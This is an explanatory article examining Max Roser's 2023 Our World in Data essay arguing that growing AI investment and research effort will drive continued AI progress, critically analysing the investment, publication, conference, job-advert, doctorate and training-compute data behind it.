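# Max Roser's 2023 essay on the growth of AI investment

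## What the essay argues and how it has been used

On 29 March 2023 the economist Max Roser published a short essay about the money and people behind artificial intelligence (AI). Roser founded Our World in Data, a free online publication that charts long-run data on global problems such as poverty and disease. A UK charity runs the site with researchers at the University of Oxford, where Roser was then a programme director at the Oxford Martin School. The essay's title contains most of his argument. It begins *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, and goes on to say that investment has since grown a great deal.

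The essay's main text is about 400 words long, followed by about 250 words of endnotes, nearly all on how to adjust investment figures for inflation. The essay presents its evidence in five charts. One shows corporate investment in AI, which is the sum of private funding of AI companies, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. The other four cover research papers on AI, attendance at AI conferences, demand for AI skills in the labour market, and doctorates.

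### The argument

Set out in steps, Roser's reasoning is as follows.

1. AI technology became steadily more powerful over the last decades.
2. It did so while little money and few researchers went into it.
3. Both the money and the research field have since grown substantially.
4. We should therefore expect AI to continue to become more powerful.

Roser reasons that if a small and poorly funded field could get as far as AI had by 2023, a large and well-funded one should achieve at least as much. This assumes that extra money and people still produce progress, and that the difficulty of further advances has not grown faster than the resources. Roser does not state this assumption. He comes closest in his last sentence, where he describes the larger resources as "leading to rapid advances in the last few years". The five charts provide no evidence for or against that causal claim, because they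 all measure inputs to AI rather than results.

Roser words the conclusion differently in different places. In the introduction he expects AI "to continue to become more powerful in the coming decades", which any further improvement would satisfy. The subtitle of the 2023 text, as Our World in Data first ran it, is stronger because it forecasts pace, saying in substance that the field should continue "to advance rapidly". In the closing sentence he still expects rapid progress but puts less weight on the evidence, writing that the contrast between past scarcity and present plenty "is one reason why I expect AI technology to continue to develop rapidly". He does not list the other reasons there.

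Roser gives no date for any particular AI ability and no rate of improvement, and he does not claim that progress will speed up. His only time frame is "the coming decades", and he does not define "rapidly". This makes the forecast modest but also hard to refute. A long stall would count against it, but a moderate slowdown might not.

Midway through the essay, Roser looks beyond the period his charts cover. He expects the growing number of students to bring more researchers and more research output in the following years, so the growth in resources would continue after 2023. He also observes that researchers were beginning to use AI to develop AI. His example, in an endnote, is neural architecture search, in which software searches through possible neural network designs that engineers would otherwise work out by hand. Other writers have based forecasts of accelerating progress on that kind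 of feedback, but Roser mentions it in two lines and draws no separate conclusion from it.

The text contains no data on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Roser comes closest in the endnote on inflation, where he remarks in parentheses that training an AI system has become much cheaper. He also attached more charts at the end, which Our World in Data put in an appendix headed "Additional charts on the rise of investments into AI technology". The heading suggests that they cover money rather than compute. Roser's text refers to none of them, so the argument rests on the five main charts.

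### The companion essays

The essay was the last of five on AI and technological change that Roser published in under four months, starting on 6 December 2022. Our World in Data's topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists them with their dates. Each covers a different part of the subject, which explains some of what the March essay leaves out.

*The brief history of artificial intelligence*, Roser's December 2022 piece, documents the progress in AI, and the March essay refers readers to it. It includes data from Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI that show compute doubling about every six months since around 2010. It also shows what AI systems could do. One chart tracks their scores on tests such as handwriting recognition, speech recognition and language understanding. It sets each system's first score at minus 100 and human performance at zero, so a line crosses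 zero when a machine beats the people who took the same test. The lines had crossed zero in every domain shown. A series of generated pictures runs from a crude black-and-white face made in 2014 to photorealistic scenes generated from written prompts in 2022.

Roser attached two cautions to the test scores. AI systems can fail in surprising ways outside the tests, and the apparent speed of progress depends partly on when researchers started measuring. If they had begun testing language understanding much earlier, the climb to human level would look far slower. Neither caution undermines the premise that AI improved a great deal, but the second makes it harder to say precisely how "rapidly" it improved, and the March essay relies on that word.

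The same December piece already contains a short version of the investment argument. Near the end, Roser writes that he sees no sign of the trends hitting limits soon and that the "fundamental trends have accelerated", referring to investment and training compute over the preceding decade. Elsewhere he is less certain about the future, noting that AI systems could not yet write long, coherent texts and that time would tell whether recent developments would slow down or even end.

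Nine days later, in *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, Roser compared corporate investment in AI with spending on the alignment problem, the problem of getting a powerful AI system to do what people actually want. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on alignment in 2020. Corporate investment in AI that year was $153 billion, more than 2,000 times as much. Roser called the neglect of safety work "frustrating and concerning". In the March essay, he treats the growth of resources only as a reason to expect progress, and does not discuss how the money is divided between making AI more powerful and making it safer.

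In *AI timelines*, published on 7 February 2023, Roser collected forecasts of when AI might match human abilities across the board. Its central chart combines the answers of 812 individual AI experts with the aggregated estimates of 315 forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus and one detailed study by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The experts disagreed widely. The 2023 version of the March essay ended by directing readers to this piece. *Technology over the long run*, published on 22 February, makes the broader case that technology can change the world dramatically within one lifetime.

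The opening paragraph of the topic page gives a shorter version of the March argument. The page's four authors, including Roser, expect AI to become more powerful and impactful because the technology has advanced steadily and investment has recently risen a great deal. They do not mention that resources were scarce earlier, so the paragraph lacks the contrast that gave Roser's essay its title.

Roser's essay left the link between inputs and results implicit. Nearly two years later, his colleague Veronika Samborska addressed it in *Scaling up* (2025). She used Epoch AI's data to argue that much of the recent improvement in AI came from building larger systems with more computing power and data, and less from scientific breakthroughs. Samborska thanks Roser for comments but does not cite his essay. Her piece is the better source on why more resources might produce more capable AI.

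### The revision of August 2024

Roser revised the essay slightly in August 2024 and noted this at the end. The 2023 version included a chart of the share of computer science doctorates in the United States and Canada that specialised in AI. Because the data source had stopped updating that series, he replaced it with a chart of the total number of AI doctoral graduates in the two countries. He also rewrote the sentence that introduces the chart and added a name to the acknowledgements.

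Roser kept the steps of the argument, the closing sentence with its "one reason", and the statement that investment in 2021 was about 30 times larger than eight years earlier. By then that comparison was out of date. On 30 August 2024 Our World in Data published a brief note, *Investment in generative AI has surged recently*, after updating its charts with newer figures. Funding for generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, had reached $22.4 billion in 2023, nearly nine times the 2022 amount, but overall investment in AI had declined since a peak in 2021. Roser's comparison therefore measures growth up to the year that was then the highest on record. The later decline does not undo the premise that resources had grown since the early 2010s, but the revised prose does not mention it.

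### Citations and reuse

There are few clear references to this essay outside Our World in Data. An education blog reposted its opening paragraphs without comment on 8 April 2023, ten days after publication. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography has an entry for the essay, with an abstract labelled as AI-generated. Other references may well exist, but these two are not evidence that the essay shaped policy or research.

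According to the machine-written abstract, the increase in resources "is expected to accelerate the development of AI technology", but Roser expects only that development will continue rapidly. A claim of acceleration needs more support, because each year's gains would have to be larger than the last. The misreading is easy to make because Roser credits greater resources with the rapid advances of recent years. A reader might infer that still more money would speed up progress further, though Roser does not claim this.

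His other AI essays circulated more widely. The World Economic Forum republished *AI timelines* in February 2023 as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*. Will Aldred (2023) shared the same essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good as effectively as possible, the day it first came out. Phillips Library at Aurora University in Illinois recommends *The brief history of artificial intelligence* in its student guide *History of AI and Neural Networks*.

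Citations of the essay are hard to count because Roser published at least three related essays in 2023, and "Roser 2023" can mean any of them. For example, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, cites "Roser 2023" on the quickening pace of technological change. Its bibliography identifies the work as *Technology over the long run*, but a search by author and year would wrongly count this as a citation of the investment essay.

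Within Our World in Data, the essay has a steadier role as the text that accompanies the investment data. The site lists it first among the related work on the page for its main investment chart, *Annual global corporate investment in artificial intelligence, by type*. The August 2024 note also ends with an invitation to find out more about how AI investment has changed over time, which could refer to Roser's essay or to the chart's own page.

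Teachers and writers can also use the charts without adopting the essay's argument. Our World in Data lets anyone reuse its visualisations under a Creative Commons licence if they credit the source, and other websites can embed them. *Data Starter* (Veal, 2025), an exercise for economics students on the British teaching site tutor2u, uses Our World in Data's chart of private investment in AI by country. Students calculate the percentage increase in the world total between 2014 and 2024, then the shares of the United States, the European Union and China in 2024. Private investment is a narrower measure than the corporate total in Roser's first chart.

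## What the corporate investment figures measure

Only one of the five charts in Roser's essay, the one on corporate investment, is about money. Its data come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which gets them from the data firm Quid (formerly NetBase Quid). Roser cites one number from the chart, an increase of "about 30-times" between 2013 and 2021. Later editions of the AI Index give a smaller multiple. Much of the money went to buying existing companies.

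### How Quid builds the series

The appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* describes how Quid identifies AI companies. Quid keeps profiles of more than 6 million private and listed companies worldwide, taken from the financial database Capital IQ, with gaps filled from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups. It searches business descriptions and websites for the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" and "deep learning". For the 2022 edition's charts of private investment, about 7,500 companies matched, and an algorithm kept the 7,000 it rated most relevant.

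Quid then adds up four types of deal involving AI companies. In a private investment, a company sells newly issued shares or debt to selected investors, such as venture capital funds. In a public offering, it sells securities to the public. In a merger or acquisition, a buyer takes more than half of a company's existing ownership, and in a minority stake deal, it buys less than half. Private investments and public offerings mostly bring new money into the company, whereas in an acquisition or minority stake deal the buyer pays the existing owners.

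Stanford HAI's private investment figures include only companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. This threshold hardly affects the total, since even a thousand companies just below it would add only $1.5 billion. Undisclosed deal amounts leave a bigger gap. Quid had no amount for 395 of the 2,959 private funding rounds it found in 2021.

Quid also counts the full value of a deal once a company matches its keyword search, which cannot measure how much of the company's business is AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* lists $2.5 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese electric car maker, as the largest private AI investment of 2022. The five largest public offerings that year included Jahez, a Saudi food delivery company. Both may well use AI, but probably spent most of the money on other things.

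### The 30-fold increase

Roser's multiple of "about 30-times" appears to rest on the 2022 edition, the latest available when he wrote. In that edition, corporate investment was $5.23 billion in 2013 and $176.47 billion in 2021, 34 times as much. US consumer prices rose by about 16% between those years, so the 2013 figure was worth about $6.1 billion in 2021 prices, and the increase after inflation was 29-fold.

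The multiple depends heavily on the starting year. Roser measured from 2013, the first and lowest year in the series. In the same edition, the total rose to $29.17 billion in 2014 and fell to $14.99 billion in 2015. After adjusting for inflation, investment in 2021 was only about five times the 2014 figure and about ten times the 2015 figure.

Days after the essay appeared, Stanford HAI published the 2023 edition of its AI Index Report, with new figures for the same years. The most recent edition, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), revised them again. The table gives the totals in billions of US dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and the growth each edition implies.

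| AI Index edition | 2013 | 2020 | 2021 | Growth 2013–2021, unadjusted | Growth 2013–2021, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.23 | 119.54 | 176.47 | 34-fold | 29-fold |
| 2023 | 14.57 | 146.74 | 276.14 | 19-fold | 16-fold |
| 2026 | 14.57 | 221.87 | 360.73 | 25-fold | 21-fold |

The multiple fell in 2023 mainly because the figure for 2013 nearly tripled, while the figure for 2021 rose by a little over half. It recovered somewhat by 2026 because Quid raised its figure for 2021 again and left its figure for 2013 unchanged. All three editions support Roser's broader claim that investment had increased substantially, but only the 2022 edition supports a multiple of 30.

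The figure for 2020 has changed even more, from $67.9 billion when the AI Index first included that year, in 2021, to more than three times that by 2026. Roser compared spending on alignment with a 2020 figure of $153 billion, which is close to what the 2023 edition's $146.74 billion comes to when adjusted to 2021 prices.

Stanford HAI explains in the 2023 edition that Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which raises the totals for some past years. The number of profiles had grown from over 6 million to over 8 million. This growth is probably only part of the explanation, because the count of AI companies that received their first funding in 2021 more than doubled, from 746 in the 2022 edition to 1,669 in the 2023 edition. The total for 2014 fell from $29.17 billion to $19.04 billion, so Quid must also have removed, redated or revalued some deals.

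Because of these revisions, comparing figures from different editions can mislead. For example, going from the 2022 edition's $5.23 billion for 2013 to the 2026 edition's $360.73 billion for 2021 gives a 69-fold increase, which neither edition supports.

### What the inflation adjustment can show

Roser explains the adjustment in his endnote on Our World in Data. Ideally, he would have used the prices of the goods and services that AI investment pays for, which might include chips, computing time and researchers' work. Dividing the investment by an index of those prices would give a volume measure, an estimate of how much the money bought. No comprehensive index like this was available, so after some debate the team chose the US Consumer Price Index, which tracks the prices of what households buy.

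With that index, the chart shows opportunity cost, or what else investors could have bought with the money. Investing $6.1 billion in AI companies in 2021 meant giving up about as many ordinary goods and services as investing $5.23 billion in 2013. The 29-fold increase is therefore in what investors gave up to invest in AI.

The figures don't measure how much more AI development investors got for their money. Because training an AI system had become much cheaper, the amount of training they could pay for probably grew more than 29-fold. If researchers' pay rose faster than consumer prices, though, the amount of research work they could pay for grew less than 29-fold.

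Takeovers raise a further difficulty that Roser does not discuss. A buyer pays for ownership of a company, and the price depends partly on stock market conditions. If share prices double, the same takeover adds twice as much to the series without providing any more money for research. Even a good price index for chips and salaries would not correct for this.

### What the 2021 total contains

In the 2022 edition, Stanford HAI divides the 2021 total into about $93.5 billion of private investment, $72 billion of mergers and acquisitions, $9.5 billion of public offerings and $1.3 billion of minority stakes. Three takeovers account for $49.4 billion, or 28% of the total. Microsoft agreed to pay $19.8 billion for Nuance, a speech recognition company with many customers in healthcare. Siemens paid $17.2 billion for Varian, which makes radiotherapy equipment, and the private equity firm Thoma Bravo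 paid $12.4 billion for Proofpoint, an email security company.

The money paid in an acquisition goes to the acquired company's former shareholders. The purchase itself adds no researchers or computers to the field, though the new owner may later spend more on AI, and high takeover prices give investors a reason to fund new AI companies. Since Roser's argument is about the resources available for developing AI, private investment is the more relevant measure.

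Private investment also grew faster than total corporate investment. According to the 2023 edition, it was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013. In the same data, it rose about 25-fold between 2013 and 2021, or 21-fold after inflation, compared with 16-fold for the total. Excluding takeovers therefore strengthens Roser's case, although the sums are much smaller.

The annual totals also depend on how Quid dates large takeovers. The 2022 edition counts Nuance under 2021, along with the $8 billion takeover of Avast, a Czech cybersecurity company. The 2023 edition lists both among the largest deals of 2022, the year the buyers completed them. Without them, the 2022 edition's total for 2021 would have been about $149 billion, and the increase since 2013 would have been about 24-fold after inflation.

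### What the totals leave out

When Our World in Data updated the chart in June 2023, it still called the data "global corporate investment in artificial intelligence", and its notes for readers were mostly about inflation. Our World in Data now gives the chart a narrower title, *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026). Its notes now begin with what the data omit: companies' internal research and development, their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) and public funding. Our World in Data warns that the series therefore underestimates total global spending on AI.

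The figures omit companies' internal research, which matters for Roser's premise that AI advanced with few resources. Some of the leading AI research of the 2010s took place inside large technology companies. Google's purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 was an external deal, but its later spending on the laboratory's salaries and computing was internal. The low figures for the early years are therefore better evidence that investors made few deals involving AI companies than that the field as a whole had little money.

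Public funding is hard to measure, but the available estimate for China is large. Stanford HAI cites research on government guidance funds, which the Chinese state sets up to earn a return and advance its industrial priorities. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. By comparison, Quid counts $131.8 billion in private investment in Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2025.

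One of the new notes is hard to reconcile with the data. Our World in Data says the deals involve privately held AI companies and that the series excludes publicly traded ones, including large technology firms. Yet Nuance, Varian, Proofpoint and Avast were all publicly traded when their buyers made their offers. The largest minority stake of 2022 was in Aveva, a software company listed in London. In the 2022 edition, Stanford HAI also describes Quid's database as covering both private and public companies.

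Quid appears not to have dropped listed companies since then. Its figure for mergers and acquisitions in 2021 rose from $119.7 billion in the 2023 edition to $175.4 billion in the 2026 edition, and removing takeovers of listed companies would probably have lowered it. The note more likely refers to the internal spending of companies such as Google and Microsoft. The series excludes that spending but counts those companies' purchases of AI businesses.

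### The fall after 2021 and the rise in 2025

The 2023 edition, which came out too late for the essay to use, also reported that corporate investment fell to $189.6 billion in 2022, about a third less than in 2021. Stanford HAI called this the first annual decrease since 2013. Quartz also reported the decline and noted that the 2022 total was still 13 times that of 2013. The decrease is the first only in the revised data, because the 2022 edition showed a decline in 2015 and a slight one in 2018.

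In the 2026 edition, the series runs as follows, again without adjustment for inflation.

| Year | Corporate investment in AI (billions of US dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 360.73 |
| 2022 | 253.25 |
| 2023 | 201.00 |
| 2024 | 253.02 |
| 2025 | 581.69 |

After inflation, corporate investment in AI in 2023 was about half its 2021 level. Most of the drop came from mergers and acquisitions, which fell from $175.4 billion to $82.3 billion, while private investment fell from $145.4 billion to $104.3 billion. Funding for AI developers therefore fell less than total investment did, and investment in generative AI was rising sharply by 2023.

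The total then more than doubled in 2025. Private investment reached $344.7 billion, about 60% of the total. A few very large rounds had a big influence. Stanford HAI counts 28 private investments of more than $1 billion, up from 15 in 2024, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round.

A larger share of investment also went to building AI systems in the recent figures than in the figures Roser had. In 2022 the largest category of private investment was medical and healthcare companies, with $6.1 billion. By 2025 it was a broad category covering AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, with $143.2 billion.

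The 2025 total is 40 times the 2013 total, or about 29 times after adjusting for inflation. In the latest data, investment took twelve years to grow by the factor that Roser reported over eight years.

### Capital expenditure and a second investment series

Much of the recent spending on AI is capital expenditure by large technology companies, which the Quid series does not count. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion in 2025, more than all the private investment Quid recorded that year. Stanford HAI puts Google's spending alone at over $150 billion, but this is probably too high, since Alphabet told investors in October 2025 to expect between $91 billion and $93 billion for the year.

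All four companies planned to increase their spending again in 2026, and some plans extend beyond that year. The 2025 announcements listed by Stanford HAI include Google's plan to invest $40 billion in data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas through 2027. They also include Stargate's plan to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. Stargate is a joint venture whose partners include OpenAI and Oracle.

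Capital expenditure is also an imperfect measure of AI investment, because it includes spending on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. It overlaps with the Quid series too, since AI developers use some of the money they raise to rent computing from the companies that build the data centres. Adding the two series would count part of that money twice. Still, the comparison shows that the Quid series leaves out several hundred billion dollars a year of spending, much of it on AI.

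The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, produces a separate series. Its figures, which appear in Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025), cover only private-market investment such as venture capital, so they are most comparable to Quid's figures for private investment, not its corporate total. CSET also relies on Crunchbase, but it identifies AI companies by industry tags as well as keywords. It excludes debt, while Quid includes debt that companies sell privately. When a deal has no published value, CSET uses the median value of similar deals.

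These differences make the CSET series a useful check on the trend in private investment, but it is not entirely independent because it shares many of the gaps in Quid's data, including government funding, internal research and data centres. It also begins in 2015, so it can't be used to check the 2013 figure behind Roser's 30-fold increase.

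## Evidence from papers, conferences, jobs and doctorates

The other four charts in Roser's Our World in Data essay cover AI publications, conference attendance, job adverts and doctorates. Roser calls their trends "similar" to the investment trend. All four have risen, but publications, attendance and doctorates grew much more slowly than corporate investment.

### AI publications

Roser says that the number of AI publications doubled in about a decade. Our World in Data gets its counts from CSET, which is also the source of the second investment series. CSET searches a collection of more than 260 million academic articles, according to Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025). It identifies those about AI using machine learning models trained on the subject tags of papers in arXiv, an open online repository.

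The count depends on which publications CSET includes. The 2025 chart covered publications in English and Chinese, while Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers only those with an English title or abstract. A paper with authors in the United States and Japan counts once for each country, and Our World in Data adds up the country figures to get the world total, so the paper appears to count twice. More international co-authorship would raise the total even if researchers wrote no more papers.

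Estimates of growth are more consistent than the definitions. The AI Index (2024), using CSET data, gives about 88,000 publications in English and Chinese in 2010 and more than 240,000 in 2022, an increase of nearly 9% a year. For its 2026 edition, Stanford HAI used a different database and classifier and counted only English-language computer science papers. It found about 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, also nearly 9% a year. Roser's doubling over a decade is slightly slower, at 7% a year.

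Publications are an output of research, so they are only indirect evidence of the resources going into it. If each researcher writes more papers, the count grows faster than the research workforce. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the papers.

Many of the people who build leading AI systems publish little about them. Universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11%, according to Stanford HAI. Yet companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Epoch AI identified in 2025, and the developers of 80 of those 95 models kept the training code private. A company that hires academics and keeps their results secret may speed up AI development while reducing the number of papers.

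### Conference attendance

The AI Index collects attendance figures from conference organisers. An early version of Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* covered thirteen conferences and warned that most took place online in 2020 and 2021. Attendance jumped because people could take part without travelling. Roser is right that conferences "have become much larger events", but part of the growth visible in 2023 came from the move online.

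Conference attendance was growing quickly before the pandemic moved conferences online. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance*, an analysis of AI Index data, reports that six of the seven largest AI conferences had 27,396 attendees in 2018. Attendance had grown by an average of 21% a year since 2011, nearly quadrupling in seven years.

In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports total attendance of 101,120 for 2025. The figures for individual conferences add up to that total only with seventeen conferences included, four more than the early chart covered, so comparing the new total with an old one could exaggerate growth. The figures also still combine online and in-person attendance, and organisers find online attendance hard to measure.

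In the attendance figures, someone who goes to three conferences counts three times, and a recruiter counts as much as a scientist. The series is good evidence that interest in AI research has grown, but it doesn't measure how many people work in the field.

### Job adverts

The data on job adverts come from Lightcast, which keeps a large database of them and measures the share of all adverts that ask for AI skills. In the United States this share reached 2.56% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. California had 170,881 AI job adverts, or 17.18% of the national total, which implies just under a million nationwide.

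Roser is right that the chart documents "the increasing importance of AI skills in the labor market", but it is weaker evidence about the resources for developing AI, because it counts jobs using AI systems as well as jobs building them. Lightcast's AI skills include experience with products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The general skill label "artificial intelligence" appeared in 1.70% of all US adverts in 2025, compared with 0.99% for machine learning and 0.20% for neural networks. Only about a quarter of AI adverts listed Python, the main programming language of AI research.

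Demand for AI skills has also grown well beyond the technology industry. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of job adverts asking for these skills rose from 7.8% to 13.2% in the information sector, from 1.0% to 1.7% in retail, and from 0.8% to 1.3% in transport and warehousing. Retailers and transport companies are probably hiring people mostly to use AI. Their adverts suggest that demand for AI products is growing, which may attract investment, but this hiring adds few people to AI research.

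The number of AI job adverts asking for Python was 391% higher in 2025 than in 2013–15, or nearly five times as high. Python became more popular over that period, so this is only a rough guide. AI's share of job adverts can also rise because employers are advertising fewer other jobs.

### Doctorates and the replaced chart

Both versions of Roser's doctorate chart rely on the Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey. *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (National Academies, 2025) describes the survey as the main source of information on doctorates in computing. The survey collects data about students and staff from North American university departments that award doctorates in computer science, computer engineering and information science.

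In August 2024, Roser replaced the share of doctorates specialising in AI with their number, saying that the data source no longer updated the share. The Computing Research Association still collects information on specialties, and its 2025 results again rank them, with AI and machine learning at the top. Inside Higher Ed reported a share of 28% from one year's survey. Our World in Data had taken the old series from the AI Index, so it was probably the AI Index that stopped updating it.

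The new chart shows AI doctorates rising from 154 in 2010 to 362 in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). It supports the same claim as the old one, that more people were entering the field, but more directly, because a rising share shows this only if the total number of doctorates isn't falling. The total rose only from 1,772 to 2,105 while AI's share roughly doubled, from about 9% to 17%, so most of the growth in AI doctorates came from students choosing AI over other parts of computer science.

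The new measure counts graduates, so it falls when fewer departments respond, while the share may hardly change. Only 61% responded for 2022, the bottom of the 61–74% range since 2010 given in Our World in Data's *Share of computer science PhDs specializing in artificial intelligence*. The chart also leaves out graduates who are unemployed, self-employed or in jobs the survey classes as "other". Stanford HAI's percentages imply that the responding departments produced about 396 AI doctorates in 2022, not the 362 shown in the chart.

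Roser used both charts to predict that the number of researchers would keep growing, but neither counts current students. So far he has been right about new AI doctorates, which rose from 388 in 2023 to 442 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The outlook is less clear. Among 63 departments that supplied data every year, the Computing Research Association found that computer science doctorates rose by 51% between 2020 and 2025, but new admissions, which affect the number of graduates several years later, fell by 16% from their 2021 peak. The association thinks the number of doctorates may be at or near its peak. AI doctorates could still increase if more students choose the subject.

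The chart covers only two countries. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China produces more AI-relevant doctorates than the United States and that the number is growing faster in China. Its definition is much broader and includes degrees in subjects such as applied mathematics and electrical engineering. Using the same list of subjects, Stanford HAI counts about 6,000 doctorates related to AI software in the United States in 2024, more than thirteen times the Taulbee figure for the two countries in the chart.

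The Taulbee figures also cover only a small part of the AI workforce. They add up to 3,391 doctorates over the fifteen years to 2024. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, had 26,380 attendees in 2025 alone. Many people in the field must have trained elsewhere, in other subjects or without a doctorate.

### How the growth rates compare

Roser gives investment growth over eight years and publication growth over about ten. Converting both to annual rates makes them comparable. If something grows by a factor of M over n years, its average annual growth is M^(1/n) − 1.

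- For a 30-fold rise over eight years, 30^(1/8) is about 1.53, so growth is 53% a year.
- For a doubling over ten years, 2^(1/10) is about 1.07, so growth is 7% a year.

Investment growing at 53% a year doubles about every 20 months. Over eight years, the number of papers grew by 7% a year, or only about 74% in total, so investment per paper rose roughly 17-fold. The table adds the doctorate and pre-pandemic conference figures. It leaves out job adverts because the Python figures are too rough a guide to the whole series.

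| Series | Period | Increase | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment, after inflation (Roser) | 2013–2021 | 30-fold | 53% |
| Attendance at six large AI conferences | 2011–2018 | 3.8-fold | 21% |
| AI doctorates, United States and Canada | 2013–2021 | 2.1-fold | 10% |
| AI publications (2026 edition) | 2013–2024 | 2.5-fold | 9% |

These measures rose along with AI investment, but more slowly. The gap does not depend on Roser's exact multiple, since even the 16-fold increase in the 2023 edition means investment grew by 41% a year. The timing also differs. Between 2021 and 2023, investment fell by about half after adjusting for inflation, while the number of new AI doctorates rose by 38%. Most students who graduated in 2023 had started their doctorates well before investment peaked.

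The numbers of people and papers grew much less than investment did, so most of the extra money must have gone to something other than hiring more researchers at the same pay. Some of it bought existing companies. The rest could have paid for more computing per researcher, higher salaries, engineers without AI doctorates, or sales and marketing. The charts don't show how much went to each.

The doctorate data limit how much of the growth in AI investment new graduates could explain. The number of new doctorates taking jobs in industry rose 2.6-fold, from 74 in 2013 to 195 in 2021. Even if companies had tripled their pay, the cost of hiring them would have risen only about eightfold.

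Roser's argument is about both "funding and brainpower", but his evidence is much stronger for funding. If AI progress depends mainly on having more skilled researchers, a 30-fold increase in investment overstates how much conditions have improved. The slower growth in doctorates matters less if money can make up for a shortage of people, for example by buying computing power.

### Papers and computing power

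Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compare research output with computing power directly. They find that over the long run AI papers and patents double about every ten years, while the available computing power doubles about every two. To explain the difference, they use a standard economic formula for how two inputs combine to produce an output:

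Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Here Y is research output, K is computing power, L is the number of people working in the field and A is their productivity. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Doubling computing power alone raises output by about 15%, while doubling the number of people alone raises it by 74%. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from US research and development firms, where about 80% of the value produced goes to employees, rather than fitting them to the AI data. Using that share to set the exponents assumes that pay reflects what workers contribute.

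The formula gives a simple explanation of the slower growth in papers. Computing power goes through half a doubling each year, and multiplying that by 0.2 gives a tenth of a doubling in output, or one doubling every ten years. But this calculation leaves out growth in the number of researchers. If that number grew by 5% a year, output would grow by about 11% a year rather than 7%. Douglas and Verstyuk include labour in their full model, and find that papers have usually fallen short of its predictions over the last decade.

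As a rough illustration, the same formula implies that Roser's 30-fold increase in investment would have doubled research output if all the money had bought computing power at constant prices and the number of researchers had stayed the same. That matches the growth in publications, but partly by luck, because investors spent much of the money on other things, computing became cheaper, and the number of researchers grew.

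Papers may also be a poor measure of recent progress. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of AI performance tests doubles every two and a half to three years, and patents have grown about as fast since 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing rose, although their main model holds it constant. As evidence, they note that the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue grew from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If computing power for AI doubled every six months, as Sevilla and colleagues found for the training of leading models, output would double every two and a half years under the formula, which fits the performance index but not the number of papers.

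Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that computing power has been the main driver of AI progress because it has grown so rapidly. In their formula, though, a small percentage increase in the number of researchers adds about four times as much to output as the same percentage increase in computing power. They therefore see a greater need for skilled researchers as improvements in computer hardware slow down. This reasoning depends on the formula's exponents staying constant while AI research changes, and on counting only people as labour, although AI systems now do some research work.

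## Whether more resources bring faster progress

Data on training compute are relevant to two claims that Roser's charts do not settle: that AI advanced for decades with few resources, and that adding resources produces further progress.

### The evidence for early scarcity

In his Our World in Data essay, Roser writes that AI received little money and scientific effort "until recently", but his investment chart begins in 2013, so it doesn't show whether funding was scarce in earlier decades. Much of the progress he points to is also recent. The generated pictures in his companion essay start in 2014, when investment was already rising, so they can't show what a poorly funded field achieves.

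The compute record gives the premise some indirect support. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), the work behind the Epoch AI data in the companion essay, estimates the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Before about 2010, training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months. That roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If compute grew only as fast as chips improved, then for decades researchers probably spent about the same on computing for each system. The estimated doubling time is based on only 19 systems, though, and doesn't cover salaries or the number of projects.

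### How money becomes capability

A developer turns money into compute by buying or renting chips and running them, often for weeks or months. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to make predictions, so that those predictions improve. With more compute, a developer can train a model with more parameters on more examples. Prediction errors then tend to shrink in a regular way, and models with smaller errors usually do better on tests.

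Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 4 to 9 months after about 2010, when deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took off. Their central estimate of 5.7 months implies that compute grew about 4.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would have grown more than 100,000-fold from 2010 to 2018, when Roser says investment began to rise rapidly. If chip performance doubled every two years, it would account for only a 16-fold increase over that period. Developers must have achieved the rest mainly by using more chips for longer and by switching to graphics processors, which suit neural networks.

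Laboratories could greatly increase their spending on training before the investment surge because training had been so cheap. A laboratory that spends $1,000 on a training run can increase its budget a thousandfold and still spend only $1 million, a tiny fraction of an investment total of several billion dollars. Large technology companies also paid for training from internal budgets, which the AI Index leaves out.

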